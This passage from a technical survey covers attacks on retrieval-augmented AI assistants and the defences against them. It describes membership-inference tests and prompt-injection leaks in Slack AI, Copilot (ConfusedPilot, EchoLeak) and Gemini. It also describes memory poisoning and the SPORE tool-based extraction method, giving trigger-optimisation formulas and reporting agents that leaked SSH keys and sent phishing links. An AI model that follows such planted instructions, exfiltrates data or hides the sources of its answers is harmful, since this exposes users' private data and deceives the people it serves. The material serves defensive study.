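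| Method | Questions per document | True positives at 1% false positives | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 1 | No adjustable threshold | 100% | 16% |
| S2MIA, text only | 1 | 2–28% | 63% | 7% |
| Hidden words | 1 | 14–80% | 93% | 97% |
| Interrogation Attack | 30 | 26–91% | 1% | 5% |

A high AUC can be misleading. On TREC-COVID with the model Command R7B, the Interrogation Attack had an AUC of 0.96, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified only 30% of the documents that were in the collection.

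The Interrogation Attack's advantage over the hidden-words method also depends on the system rewording questions. When the system passed questions to Llama 3.1 8B unchanged, the hidden-words method found 75–99% of the documents that were in the collection at that rate, compared with 33–78% for the Interrogation Attack. Rewording cut the hidden-words figures to 37–80%.

The detection rates are per question, so they understate the chance that an attack using 30 questions would be flagged at least once. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, that chance would be about 79%. A flag wouldn't necessarily expose the attacker, because Lakera Guard also flagged 13% of genuine questions from a medical chatbot.

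### The same test with five questions

The strongest result from 2026 comes from MEntA, which Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Five Queries Are Enough*. It uses five open questions per document instead of 30 yes-or-no ones. A small model then checks whether the document supports each sentence of the answer. For example, a letter prescribing 500 mg twice daily supports an answer that gives the dose as 1 g a day, even though the two share few words.

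A reply scores +1 if it contains at least one supported sentence and −1 if it amounts to "I don't know". The final score is the average over the five questions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MEntA detected 90.6% of the documents that were in the SciDocs collection when Phi-4 14B answered. Its detection rate ranged from 31% to 91% across four models and the same three collections, close to what the Interrogation Attack achieved with 30 questions in its designers' tests. The two sets of tests used different retrievers, and only the earlier set involved rewording every question.

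Nguyen and colleagues also ran the Interrogation Attack with five questions. In 11 of 12 tests, it identified none of the documents in the collection at a 1% false-positive rate. Guessing probably explains much of this, because a system that answers five yes-or-no questions at random gets them all right one time in 32, or about 3%. Even requiring a perfect score therefore can't bring the false-positive rate down to 1%. Open questions are much harder to get right by luck. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) also makes guessing harder by giving the system an exam that includes fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions.

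A GPT-4 detector flagged 6–26% of the MEntA attack's questions, depending on the collection, and 3–15% of ordinary questions. Mirabel, a detector that looks for questions unusually close to a single stored document, flagged 45–99% of the attack questions but also 52–88% of ordinary ones. On TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged ordinary questions more often than MEntA's.

### What else can produce the same answers

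A system may answer questions about an absent document because it has fetched a similar one. Naseh and colleagues removed near-copies of the absent documents from their collections before testing. Even so, for one absent SciDocs paper, the system fetched the same related paper for all 30 questions and could answer from it. Anderson and colleagues checked only for exact copies, and found one among the 2,000 absent Enron emails.

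How much this error matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. If the clinic doesn't have the referral letter but has a discharge summary that repeats it, the test wrongly indicates that the letter is in the collection, but the attacker still learns that the clinic has that information about the patient.

The model may also have learned the facts in training. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 23 of 30 questions about an absent NFCorpus document without any retrieved text. Hiding hard-to-guess words or asking about details specific to the document reduces this problem. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their specific questions with general ones on the same topic, the AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.21.

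With retrieval switched off, the AUC fell to 0.48–0.52, which shows that the questions themselves didn't give away which documents were present. The test doesn't rule out an effect from the model's prior knowledge. Without retrieval, the system has no access to either group of documents, so we would expect a result near 0.5 even if the model knew every paper in both. The benchmarks consist largely of published research, which models may have seen in training. A private letter should cause fewer false positives from prior knowledge.

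A document can also be in the collection without the retriever fetching it, though this was rare in the experiments. Anderson and colleagues found that the retriever fetched over 95% of the stored texts when asked about them. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, 93–99% of the reworded questions fetched the right document. So when an attack missed a document, the model usually had the text and still answered badly. A real assistant may also hide documents that the asker has no permission to see. If that access control works, the asker can't tell a hidden document from one that isn't in the collection.

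### Testing for one's own documents

A writer or publisher can use the same test to check whether a company has put their texts into its collection without permission. Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to protect data producers, because some developers now store copyrighted text for retrieval instead of training on it. The owner also already has the document to test for, which an attacker may not.

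One match at a false-positive rate of 1% is weak evidence for an accusation. Testing many documents gives stronger evidence. If a company holds none of a newspaper's articles, 100 tests should produce about one false match, and ten or more would occur by chance less than once in a million such sets of tests. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent. A model that learned one of the newspaper's articles in training has probably learned others, so it may produce several false matches.

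Marking the texts before publication avoids much of this difficulty. Ward, a method that Jovanović, Staab and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a language model rewrite the owner's documents with a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. At each step a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red", and the model favours green ones. If a RAG system fetches the marked text and reuses enough of its wording, its answers will contain too many green tokens as well. The owner asks about the documents, pools the answers and calculates

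z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answers, g is how many are green, and γ is the share that would be green in unmarked text. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 1,080 of 2,000 tokens are green. The expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is 1,000, so z is about 3.6, and a result that high would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tests.

The owner can therefore choose the false-positive rate in advance, without any reference documents. A model that can already state the facts, or that fetches someone else's article about them, should not favour green tokens. The rate of missed cases is harder to predict because it depends on how much of the wording the system reuses. Heavy paraphrasing weakens the pattern, so the owner needs more answers to detect it. The method doesn't work for texts that are already circulating unmarked. A positive result also doesn't show whether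 a company stored a copy or its assistant just fetched the owner's own web page.

An auditor with access to the system has other options. Xu and colleagues list two methods, S-RAG and SMA, that adapt membership inference for privacy audits and for tracing an answer to its source. SMA isolates the words that come from fetched documents by turning retrieval on and off. An owner testing from outside can't control retrieval this way.

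## What happens when planted text and private data meet in one prompt?

An instruction in a planted document can make an assistant disclose private text to someone who isn't allowed to read it and may never have used the assistant. The attacker writes the instruction, and an employee who is allowed to read the text unknowingly provides access by asking the assistant a question.

Greshake and colleagues described such attacks in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), and Xu and colleagues credit them with establishing indirect prompt injection as a route of attack. Unlike a direct prompt injection, where the user types the hostile instruction and usually sees the result, an indirect one uses one person's instruction to expose another person's documents.

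### From an upload to a leak

In the headphone example, the question (0, 1) fetched the staff note on warehouse shifts and the customer's PDF. Suppose an employee asked that question, and the PDF contains an instruction for the model to add everything else it has received to a web address on the customer's site. The employee is allowed to read the staff note, though the customer isn't, so a permission check would let the retriever fetch it, and both texts would end up in one prompt. If the model follows the instruction, its answer ends with an innocent-looking link that has the note's contents in its address.

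When the employee clicks the link, their browser sends the whole address to the customer's server, where the customer can read it in the access log. Text can also leak without a click if the assistant displays images from the web. An image address can carry stolen text just as a link can, and the browser requests each image as soon as the answer appears.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker wrote, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of them can't leak data like this. Even with all three, the attack depends on the retriever fetching the planted text and the model following the instructions in it.

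### Getting the instruction fetched

Many experiments on indirect prompt injection skip retrieval. They put the hostile text straight into the prompt, or have the user ask about the latest email when that email is the attacker's. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether such text would come up in ordinary searches. (This Chang is not the one behind AuthChain.) They planted an instruction in 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and without extra preparation it never reached the top five results.

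Their solution resembles PoisonedRAG's split between a piece that gets the text retrieved and a piece that does the harm. They put a short string of tokens, x, in front of the instruction, D, and look for the x that maximises

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x + D))

where q is the target question and E is the embedding model. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or the stored documents, but does need to be able to send texts to the embedding model and receive their embeddings. Commercial providers sell this service to anyone.

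The search starts by drawing 5,000 random strings of ten tokens. The attacker scores them all, keeps the best 20%, and counts which tokens appear in each position. Those tokens then become more likely in the next draw:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share among the best strings

If a token has a 10% probability in the third position and appears there in 30% of the best strings, an α of 0.55 raises its probability to 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.30, or 21%. After 30 rounds, the attacker has scored 150,000 strings, which costs about $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

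On seven of the 11 collections, a string of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five for nearly every question. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS-MARCO, that document's similarity to the question averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An attacker therefore has more trouble with subjects on which the shop already has many good pages.

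Chang and colleagues tested only retrieval by embeddings. They acknowledge that they did not try hybrid search or a reranker, so their near-perfect results may not carry over to systems that use either.

### What the model did with it

To see what happens after retrieval, Chang and colleagues took one Enron employee's mailbox and ten questions the employee might ask about it. They planted one email for each question. In the most serious test, the email contained instructions to run a program that would send out the user's SSH keys, files that let a computer log in to servers. They tried this on a single agent with access to email and a programming tool, and on a team of agents in which a coordinator assigns tasks. The table shows how often the keys left the machine, averaged over five runs.

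| How the instruction reached the system | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, team | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | GPT-4o-mini, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placed directly in the input | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Fetched, with the question copied in front | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Fetched, with a tuned string in front | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Fetched, with both in front | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

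GPT-4o almost always refused when it worked alone but usually complied as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent that runs programs gets its code from a teammate it trusts and never sees the email or the user's question. GPT-4o was less cautious about ordinary office tasks. When the planted email told the single agent to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts, it did so in 92–99% of the tests with fetched emails.

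In the key-theft tests, emails that repeated the question always reached the top five, as the tuned emails did, so the tuned string did not cause these high rates by improving retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's team leaked the keys more often in response to the emails that repeated the question than to the tuned ones. The string clearly improved retrieval in only one of the email tests, which used a self-copying phishing message. In that test, the tuned emails always reached the top five, while those that repeated the question did so 56–63% of the time.

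### Flaws that researchers demonstrated in products

#### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers questions about a company's Slack messages. It searches the private channels the asker belongs to and every public channel in the workspace, including ones the asker has never joined. Anyone with an account could therefore write text that Slack AI might fetch for a colleague.

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security products, describes a test in which a user had stored an API key (a password for software) in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it returned a fake error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, and clicking it sent the key to the attacker.

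The attacker didn't need to know the key. The victim had little chance of tracing the leak because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, which produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

On August 14, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began drawing on uploaded files and connected drives as well. An outsider without an account might then have been able to plant an instruction in a PDF that an employee later uploaded. PromptArmor thought this was highly likely to work but had finished testing before the change.

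Slack first replied, on August 19, that the evidence was insufficient and that all members are meant to be able to search public channels. PromptArmor published its post the next day, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its security update, Slack (2024) wrote that someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but it didn't explain what the patch changed.

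#### ConfusedPilot, 2024

An untrustworthy employee can do similar damage by sharing a document. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions using a company's shared files. The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which someone with few permissions tricks a program with more permissions into acting for them.

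In one test scenario, a saleswoman at an invented company wanted to mislead a director about jacket sales. When she added only a false report, Copilot presented it next to the genuine one, with links to both, which would probably have made the director suspicious. When she added a claim that her report overrode all others, Copilot left out the genuine figures. Adding a request not to cite her report, on privacy grounds, removed the link to it. Labelling her report confidential made Copilot refuse to discuss jacket sales at all, even though the genuine report was still available.

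RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly a planted document took effect by repeating one question until the answer changed. The overriding sentence worked after 74 seconds with one planted document among 100 genuine ones on the same topic, and after almost seven minutes with 50 among 500. The slowest confidentiality test took about 12 minutes.

They also found that Copilot continued to use documents after their owner had deleted them, because it searched a stored index that still contained them. A planted report remained in the answers for about 42 seconds after deletion, with a dead link as its source, and a genuine document remained for about 164 seconds. If someone shares a confidential file by mistake and deletes it at once, a colleague could still get its contents from Copilot for up to three minutes. False content can last much longer if an employee saves Copilot's answer as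 a new document, which Copilot may then retrieve for other people.

All of this used test documents, and the paper identifies no real victims. It suggests defences, such as checking fetched documents for instructions, but doesn't report a fix from Microsoft.

#### EchoLeak, 2025

The EchoLeak attack affected the same product, but the attacker could be a complete outsider. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the attacker logging in or the victim clicking anything. The attack combined several tricks, including one that got the email past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and another that defeated the software that removed suspicious links from answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context.

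Aim Labs reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in real attacks and that users didn't need to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* also reports no evidence of malicious use.

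Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the basic version, the victim has to click a link, as in the Slack AI attack. EchoLeak removed that step, so the victim had no chance to notice a strange address before the data left.

#### GeminiJack, 2025

In December 2025, the security company Noma Security described another demonstration, this time of a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which it called GeminiJack. An outsider could plant the instruction in a shared Google document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant could fetch the instruction, collect material from the employee's other files and messages, and send it out through an image address. Google worked with Noma and changed how the product handled retrieved content.

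The lack of known victims in these cases is only mildly reassuring, because Slack and Microsoft could report only what they had noticed. In PromptArmor's test, the answer did not refer to the attacker's message, and an employee who clicked the link might have remembered only an error message.

### Attempts in the wild

Companies are already trying to influence assistants through stored memories, although the known attempts are for promotion rather than theft. In a 2026 report, Microsoft describes a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button.

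Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes such buttons easy to produce, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often by AI systems.

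These attempts targeted real users, but the report doesn't include how many people clicked or how many assistants changed their recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says that it has added protections to Copilot and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The instruction arrives as the user's own question instead of in a fetched document, so strictly speaking this isn't indirect prompt injection. Once in memory, however, it behaves much like a poisoned document, because the assistant can draw on it in later conversations. The harm is a biased recommendation, which the user is likely to take for the assistant's own assessment, though nothing private leaves the system.

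### When a question becomes a stored record

MINJA, a 2025 attack, plants records through ordinary conversation. It targets agents that look up past exchanges as examples of how to handle a new question.

Suppose the headphone shop's assistant works like this, and an attacker wants questions about model A to get the answers for model B. The attacker asks about model A and adds a remark that its records have moved to model B's page. The assistant follows the remark, explains its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter remarks, until the assistant supplies the false step by itself. Its memory now holds an ordinary-looking question with the false reasoning attached. When another customer asks about model A, the assistant may retrieve that exchange and copy the reasoning.

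An attacker can use MINJA without an upload form or access to the stored records, but only if several users share a memory. An operator who keeps each customer's memory separate prevents one customer's planted records from reaching another.

#### Extracting an isolated memory through a tool

Separate memories also stop one user from questioning the assistant about another user's past. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) showed that private memories can still leak through the tools an assistant uses, such as a weather service or a booking system. The assistant often sends a tool some of what it remembers about the user, and the tool's reply goes back into the prompt.

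Their attack, SPORE, assumes the attacker runs one of these tools. In a simple version, every reply from the tool would include a command to send back any retrieved memories and text on a chosen topic to steer the next retrieval. The repeated command makes the replies keep fetching the same records, as the copying commands do in other extraction attacks.

SPORE separates the two over several replies:

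- The first reply contains only the command, which remains in the assistant's short-term memory of the conversation.
- The next replies contain only steering text. The assistant retrieves memories that match it and passes them to the tool, as the command requires.
- The last reply, sent before the platform's limit on tool calls, plants a note that restarts the attack when the user asks something else.

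To choose the steering text, the attacker either stays close to the edge of the topics found so far or looks for a new one, and switches between these approaches after four replies in a row that reveal nothing new. For new topics, the attacker groups the stolen records into clusters and scores each candidate keyword a by its distance from the nearest cluster centre c:

score(a) = min over c of (1 − cos(a, c))

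A keyword with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two centres scores 0.1, because it is very close to one of them. A keyword with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.5, so the attacker tries it first.

Gao and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini a memory of 200 medical exchanges and tested three situations. The "trigger" in the table is a user question that makes the agent call the malicious tool.

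| Situation | Triggers | Records stolen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users call the tool constantly | 200 | 80.0% |
| The tool runs once per conversation, and the user then asks about other things | 1 | 14.0% |
| Same | 5 | 25.0% |
| Same | 20 | 47.0% |
| The tool runs once, and the user later starts new conversations | 1 | 76.5% |

In the first situation, older extraction attacks that Gao and colleagues had adapted to work through a tool did much worse. RAG-Thief recovered 30.0% of the records and IKEA 12.5%.

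The 76.5% recovery from a single trigger depends on what the user asks afterward. The attacker hides the restarting note in the agent's long-term memory, inside a routine exchange about last week's plans. The user then asks 200 more questions on similar everyday subjects, giving the agent many chances to retrieve the note. When the questions had little to do with the note's subject, the attack still recovered 42.0%.

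The memory was also small, with only 200 records. The agent retrieved three at a time, so by the coverage formula for random fetching, 200 random retrievals would have reached about 95% of them. SPORE's 80.0% is impressive for an attacker who can communicate with the agent only through a tool's replies, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on years of conversations. The attack was also fairly easy to notice, because in the first situation the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the users' questions, and the other responses would have looked like malfunctions.

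Gao and colleagues then set up test agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with a widely used memory module called Mem0. They recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the situation. Only three of the six results exceeded 50%, although they write that most did. The tests involved no real users' data.

Telling the agent never to transmit private data reduced the rate from 80.0% to 32.5%. Using a second model to screen the tool's replies for instructions reduced it from 80.0% to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which memories each tool may receive, because software can enforce that limit even if planted text has changed the model's behavior.

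### How answers help an attacker revise planted text

A customer who plants a ticket about opened headphones and then questions the shop's public chatbot may be able to tell from the reply which of PoisonedRAG's two conditions the ticket failed to meet. If the chatbot mentions the ticket but still gives the true returns period, the system probably retrieved the ticket but the model didn't follow it. If the reply shows no trace of the ticket, it's more likely that the system didn't retrieve it.

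These signals can mislead an attacker. In PromptArmor's first test, Slack AI used the attacker's message without citing it, so an attacker relying on citations would have concluded that it hadn't been fetched. Copilot needed minutes to start using some planted documents, so an impatient attacker might discard a draft that would have worked. Repeating the question, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues did, solves the problem of delay but takes extra queries.

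Several published attacks include this kind of testing. Xu and colleagues list *The RAG Paradox*, which uses live feedback from the target, and MIRAGE, which invents likely users to guess their questions and then refines its text using the system's responses. In SPORE, the attacker first practises on a private account, registering as an ordinary user, filling the account's memory with test records, and rewriting the command until the agent returns as many of those records as possible.

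Chang and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much feedback could help, although their attacker receives a precise similarity score for every draft, which is far more informative than an answer. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, planted text that copied the start of the question reached the top five about 20% of the time. Text revised using the scores typically did so more than 80% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of revision, because both methods were limited to 20 tokens and ArguAna's questions average 193 words, so the copies contained only a small part of each question.

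Answers could also reveal which embedding model a system uses, which would help an attacker a lot. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, Chang and colleagues tuned text for each of eight embedding models and tried it on all the others. A system using OpenAI's model fetched text tuned for that model 90% of the time and text tuned for the other seven 0–30% of the time, or 20% on average. All the published rates are multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample, but the gap is wide. An attacker could plant one version for each likely model, see which one affects the answers, and then tune every later document for the right model.

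Feedback is less valuable to an attacker who can upload freely. If each draft has an independent 20% chance of being fetched, five drafts give a 67% chance that at least one is fetched, even if the attacker never sees an answer. But an attacker who does see answers can stop at the first success and delete the failures, so the operator has one suspicious document to find instead of five.

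## How well can poisoned documents be kept out, filtered or traced?

Published filters stop most copies of the standard attacks but do much worse when the planted text lacks the features they detect. The defence that works best across attacks also makes the assistant less accurate when it isn't under attack.

Most of this evidence concerns documents that are already in the knowledge base. Of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only four focus mainly on protecting the knowledge base, although most of the attack papers describe attacks that start there.

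### At upload

An operator can keep a stranger's text out of the answers by not indexing it. The headphone shop could leave customers' tickets out of its knowledge base, or index only summaries that staff write. It would lose some useful detail, and an employee or someone with a stolen password could still plant a document.

Even one poisoned entry can have a large effect. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) added one false rule, written to match many kinds of command, to a collection of 60. The rule reached the model's input for 17 of 20 test commands.

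Source records, also called provenance, store who submitted each document, when, and through which channel. The similarity formula ignores authorship, but a system with source records could rank a page by the returns manager above a customer's ticket. Xu and colleagues list two such designs. *D-RAG* spreads source records and access control across several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to tie an answer to its supporting evidence. Cryptographic records can show where a text came from and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't show that it is true.

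Quarantine keeps new uploads out of the index until a person or a program has checked them. This delays indexing and takes staff time. If the shop receives 2,000 tickets a week and an automatic check flags 2% of them, someone has to read 40 tickets a week, nearly all of them harmless.

If a system keeps each customer's documents in a separate collection and searches only that collection to answer their questions, a poisoned ticket can mislead only the customer who filed it. This doesn't protect staff whose assistant searches everyone's tickets.

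Duplicate checks look for repeated text. A check for exact copies would miss PoisonedRAG's five passages, because a language model words each false claim differently. Perplexity checks look for text that a language model finds hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_i )

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it, and n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of random tokens might score in the thousands, so this check should catch the gibberish that some attacks rely on. It is much weaker against fluent false passages. Munir and colleagues write that false passages from a language model are often more fluent than genuine web pages.

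These upload controls are common-sense recommendations, but the experiments below don't measure their effect, because each experiment begins with the planted text already stored. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, for example, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) expect signed source records and human review to limit how much an attacker can add, but they don't test either. Product fixes add little evidence. Slack, for example, didn't explain what its patch changed.

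### Filtering what the retriever fetched

A filter that runs after retrieval has only a few passages to check and has access to the question they are meant to answer. Changing the retriever can also help. For example, hybrid retrieval helps against attackers who ignore keywords.

#### TrustRAG

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *TrustRAG* that an attacker who plants several texts for one question usually produces them in the same way and aims them all at that question. The texts' embeddings therefore lie unusually close together. TrustRAG uses K-means to sort the fetched passages into two groups by embedding, then looks for a suspiciously tight group. Before discarding a group, it uses ROUGE-L to check how much wording the members share. A group of one planted text and several honest ones shares less wording, so this check protects it from being discarded.

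A single planted text can't be detected by comparing it with other planted texts, so TrustRAG adds a second stage. The model first writes what it can about the question without using the fetched passages. It then compares this with the passages, groups the claims that agree, drops those that look malicious or irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. Based on this description, the second stage takes about three model calls, while an ordinary system takes one.

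Zhou and colleagues tested both stages on Mistral Nemo 12B, with one PoisonedRAG text per question. The first stage alone reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA but barely changed it on MS-MARCO (43% and 44%). With both stages, the success rate fell to 11–13% on all three question sets, and accuracy without an attack did not change.

The second stage works better when the model already knows the answer. On NQ, Mistral Nemo answered 70% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 69% with it, so a defence could do well on NQ by ignoring the documents. A model doesn't know the headphone shop's returns policy, so the comparison with its own memory would offer much less protection there.

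#### TRIS

TRIS, from September 2026, puts three checks between the retriever and the model:

- Clustering: a second embedding model re-embeds the passages, K-means sorts them into three groups, and the filter keeps only the largest.
- Question overlap: the filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if they share too many words or short runs of words.
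- Consistency: a model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. It drops a passage only if the passage strongly contradicts that answer and gives no evidence of a legitimate update. If it isn't sure, it keeps the passage.

In Munir and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5-turbo and 50 fetched passages, the first two checks cut the black-box attack's success rate from 64–87% to 3% on NQ, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS-MARCO. The protected system answered 74%, 58% and 76% of the questions correctly while under attack, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% for an unprotected system that was not under attack.

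The next table shows what each check contributed on NQ. The white-box texts no longer open with an exact copy of the question.

| Checks in use | Black-box success | White-box success | Added time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | About 74% | None |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Question overlap | 4% | About 71% | 8 ms |
| Consistency | 68% | About 71% | 2.9 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
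| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

Nearly all of the black-box result comes from checking whether a document copies the question. That check would presumably also discard genuine entries in the shop's FAQ, since they open with the question too. Munir and colleagues tested mainly on encyclopedia and web text, so their results give little indication of how often this would happen.

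An attacker can avoid the overlap check by rewording the copied question. For NQ questions, the retriever still fetched an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts, and the overlap check removed practically none of them. With the first two checks on, the reworded attack succeeded on 32% of NQ questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Adding the consistency check lowered the NQ figure to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

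Clustering also discards a lot of legitimate text. In the NQ test, it removed an average of about 17 of the 50 passages per question but left 2.5 of the five planted texts. These averages imply that it removed about half of the planted texts and a third of the legitimate ones. On HotpotQA, it removed about half of the planted texts and 27% of the legitimate ones.

TRIS fails when the system fetches only five passages, the number used in many of the attack experiments. The attack then succeeded on 85–93% of questions, compared with 3–4% when the system fetched ten or more passages. Munir and colleagues explain that clustering is unreliable with so few passages. A fallback rule may also contribute, because TRIS passes every passage to the model if its checks reject them all.

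Munir and colleagues also tested rival systems more fairly than most papers do. TrustRAG did about as well as TRIS on NQ and HotpotQA but let through more attacks on MS-MARCO (20%, compared with 4% for TRIS). When the researchers switched on TrustRAG's consistency check and used reworded attacks on 30 questions, the two systems performed indistinguishably, and the researchers withdrew any claim that TRIS resists such attacks better.

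### Collections with a known structure

Filtering is easier when an operator knows what a normal document looks like. Solanki and colleagues (July 2026) tested this on rules for simulated military drones and robots. Each of the 60 genuine rules belongs to one of three categories: workflow, rules of engagement, or capability.

To match many different commands, their planted rules mix vocabulary from all three categories. A genuine rule is close in meaning to others in its own category and farther from the rest. The filter finds the distance d_c from a rule to its nearest neighbour in each category c, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and calculates

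spread = (largest d_c) − (smallest d_c)

The filter blocks any rule whose distances have a spread below 0.17. A rule with distances of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40 has a spread of 0.30 and passes this test, while one with distances of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.34 has a spread of 0.09 and fails. The filter also blocks rules that fall outside a boundary drawn around the genuine rules by a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for detecting outliers.

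The filter caught all 24 planted rules and flagged none of the 60 genuine ones. It added 7 milliseconds per command and no model calls. K-means caught 13 of the planted rules, and two methods that look for isolated points caught none, because the planted rules lie near the middle of the collection.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Solanki and colleagues tested the filter on the same rules they had used to set its threshold, which was the midpoint of the gap between the genuine and planted rules. The support vector machine on its own also caught all 24 planted rules, with one false alarm, so the test doesn't show that the category check is needed. An attacker could write a rule in the style of a single category, and Solanki and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The filter also deletes flagged rules permanently, so the collection could lose a genuine rule that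 spans two categories.

Apurba and colleagues used labels in a similar way. Their system classifies network traffic by fetching similar past records, and the attacker adds records of real attacks relabelled as harmless. The filter compares each record's embedding with the average embedding of every class and penalises records that lie closer to another class's average than to that of their labelled class.

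The recovery measure, which compares the defended system with an unattacked one, was 1.0 when 1% of the records were false and 0.57 when 30% were. Moving suspicious records down the ranking worked better than removing them. Even without an attack, however, the underlying system scored only 0.27 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary classifier on the same traffic.

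### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary system, one planted passage can change how the model reads all the others. RobustRAG, a defence from Xiang, Wu and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this. It splits the fetched passages into groups of one or more, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

The idea resembles a vote. Suppose the headphone shop's system fetches five passages about opened headphones, and the model gives one answer per passage. The true answer, "14 days", beats "90 days" by four votes to one if one passage is poisoned, and by three to two if two are. If three are poisoned, the false answer wins. PoisonedRAG's five texts can fill all five places, leaving no passage to support the true answer.

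Real answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "14 days" and "two weeks". Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. In one, software extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives the model only the frequent keywords, from which it writes a final reply. In the other, the system combines the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word after reading each group. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much one group can influence the total.

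#### What the guarantee covers

RobustRAG is unusual in having a formal guarantee, which applies to one question at a time. If an attacker can add up to k′ passages to the fetched set, an algorithm calculates τ, a lower bound on the answer's quality score. The bound holds whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole system. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, a τ of 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

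On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered up to 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38%. It might still answer the other questions correctly under attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none. Xiang and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and mostly allowed the attacker one passage in ten. According to Xu and colleagues, the guaranteed share was 69–71% when the questions were multiple-choice, probably because fixed options are easier to count.

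The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber planted ones. An honest majority isn't enough, because many honest passages don't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of fetched documents lack it. In a set of five, only one or two may support "14 days", and the rest will produce no useful answer. One planted passage could then tie the vote and two could win it.

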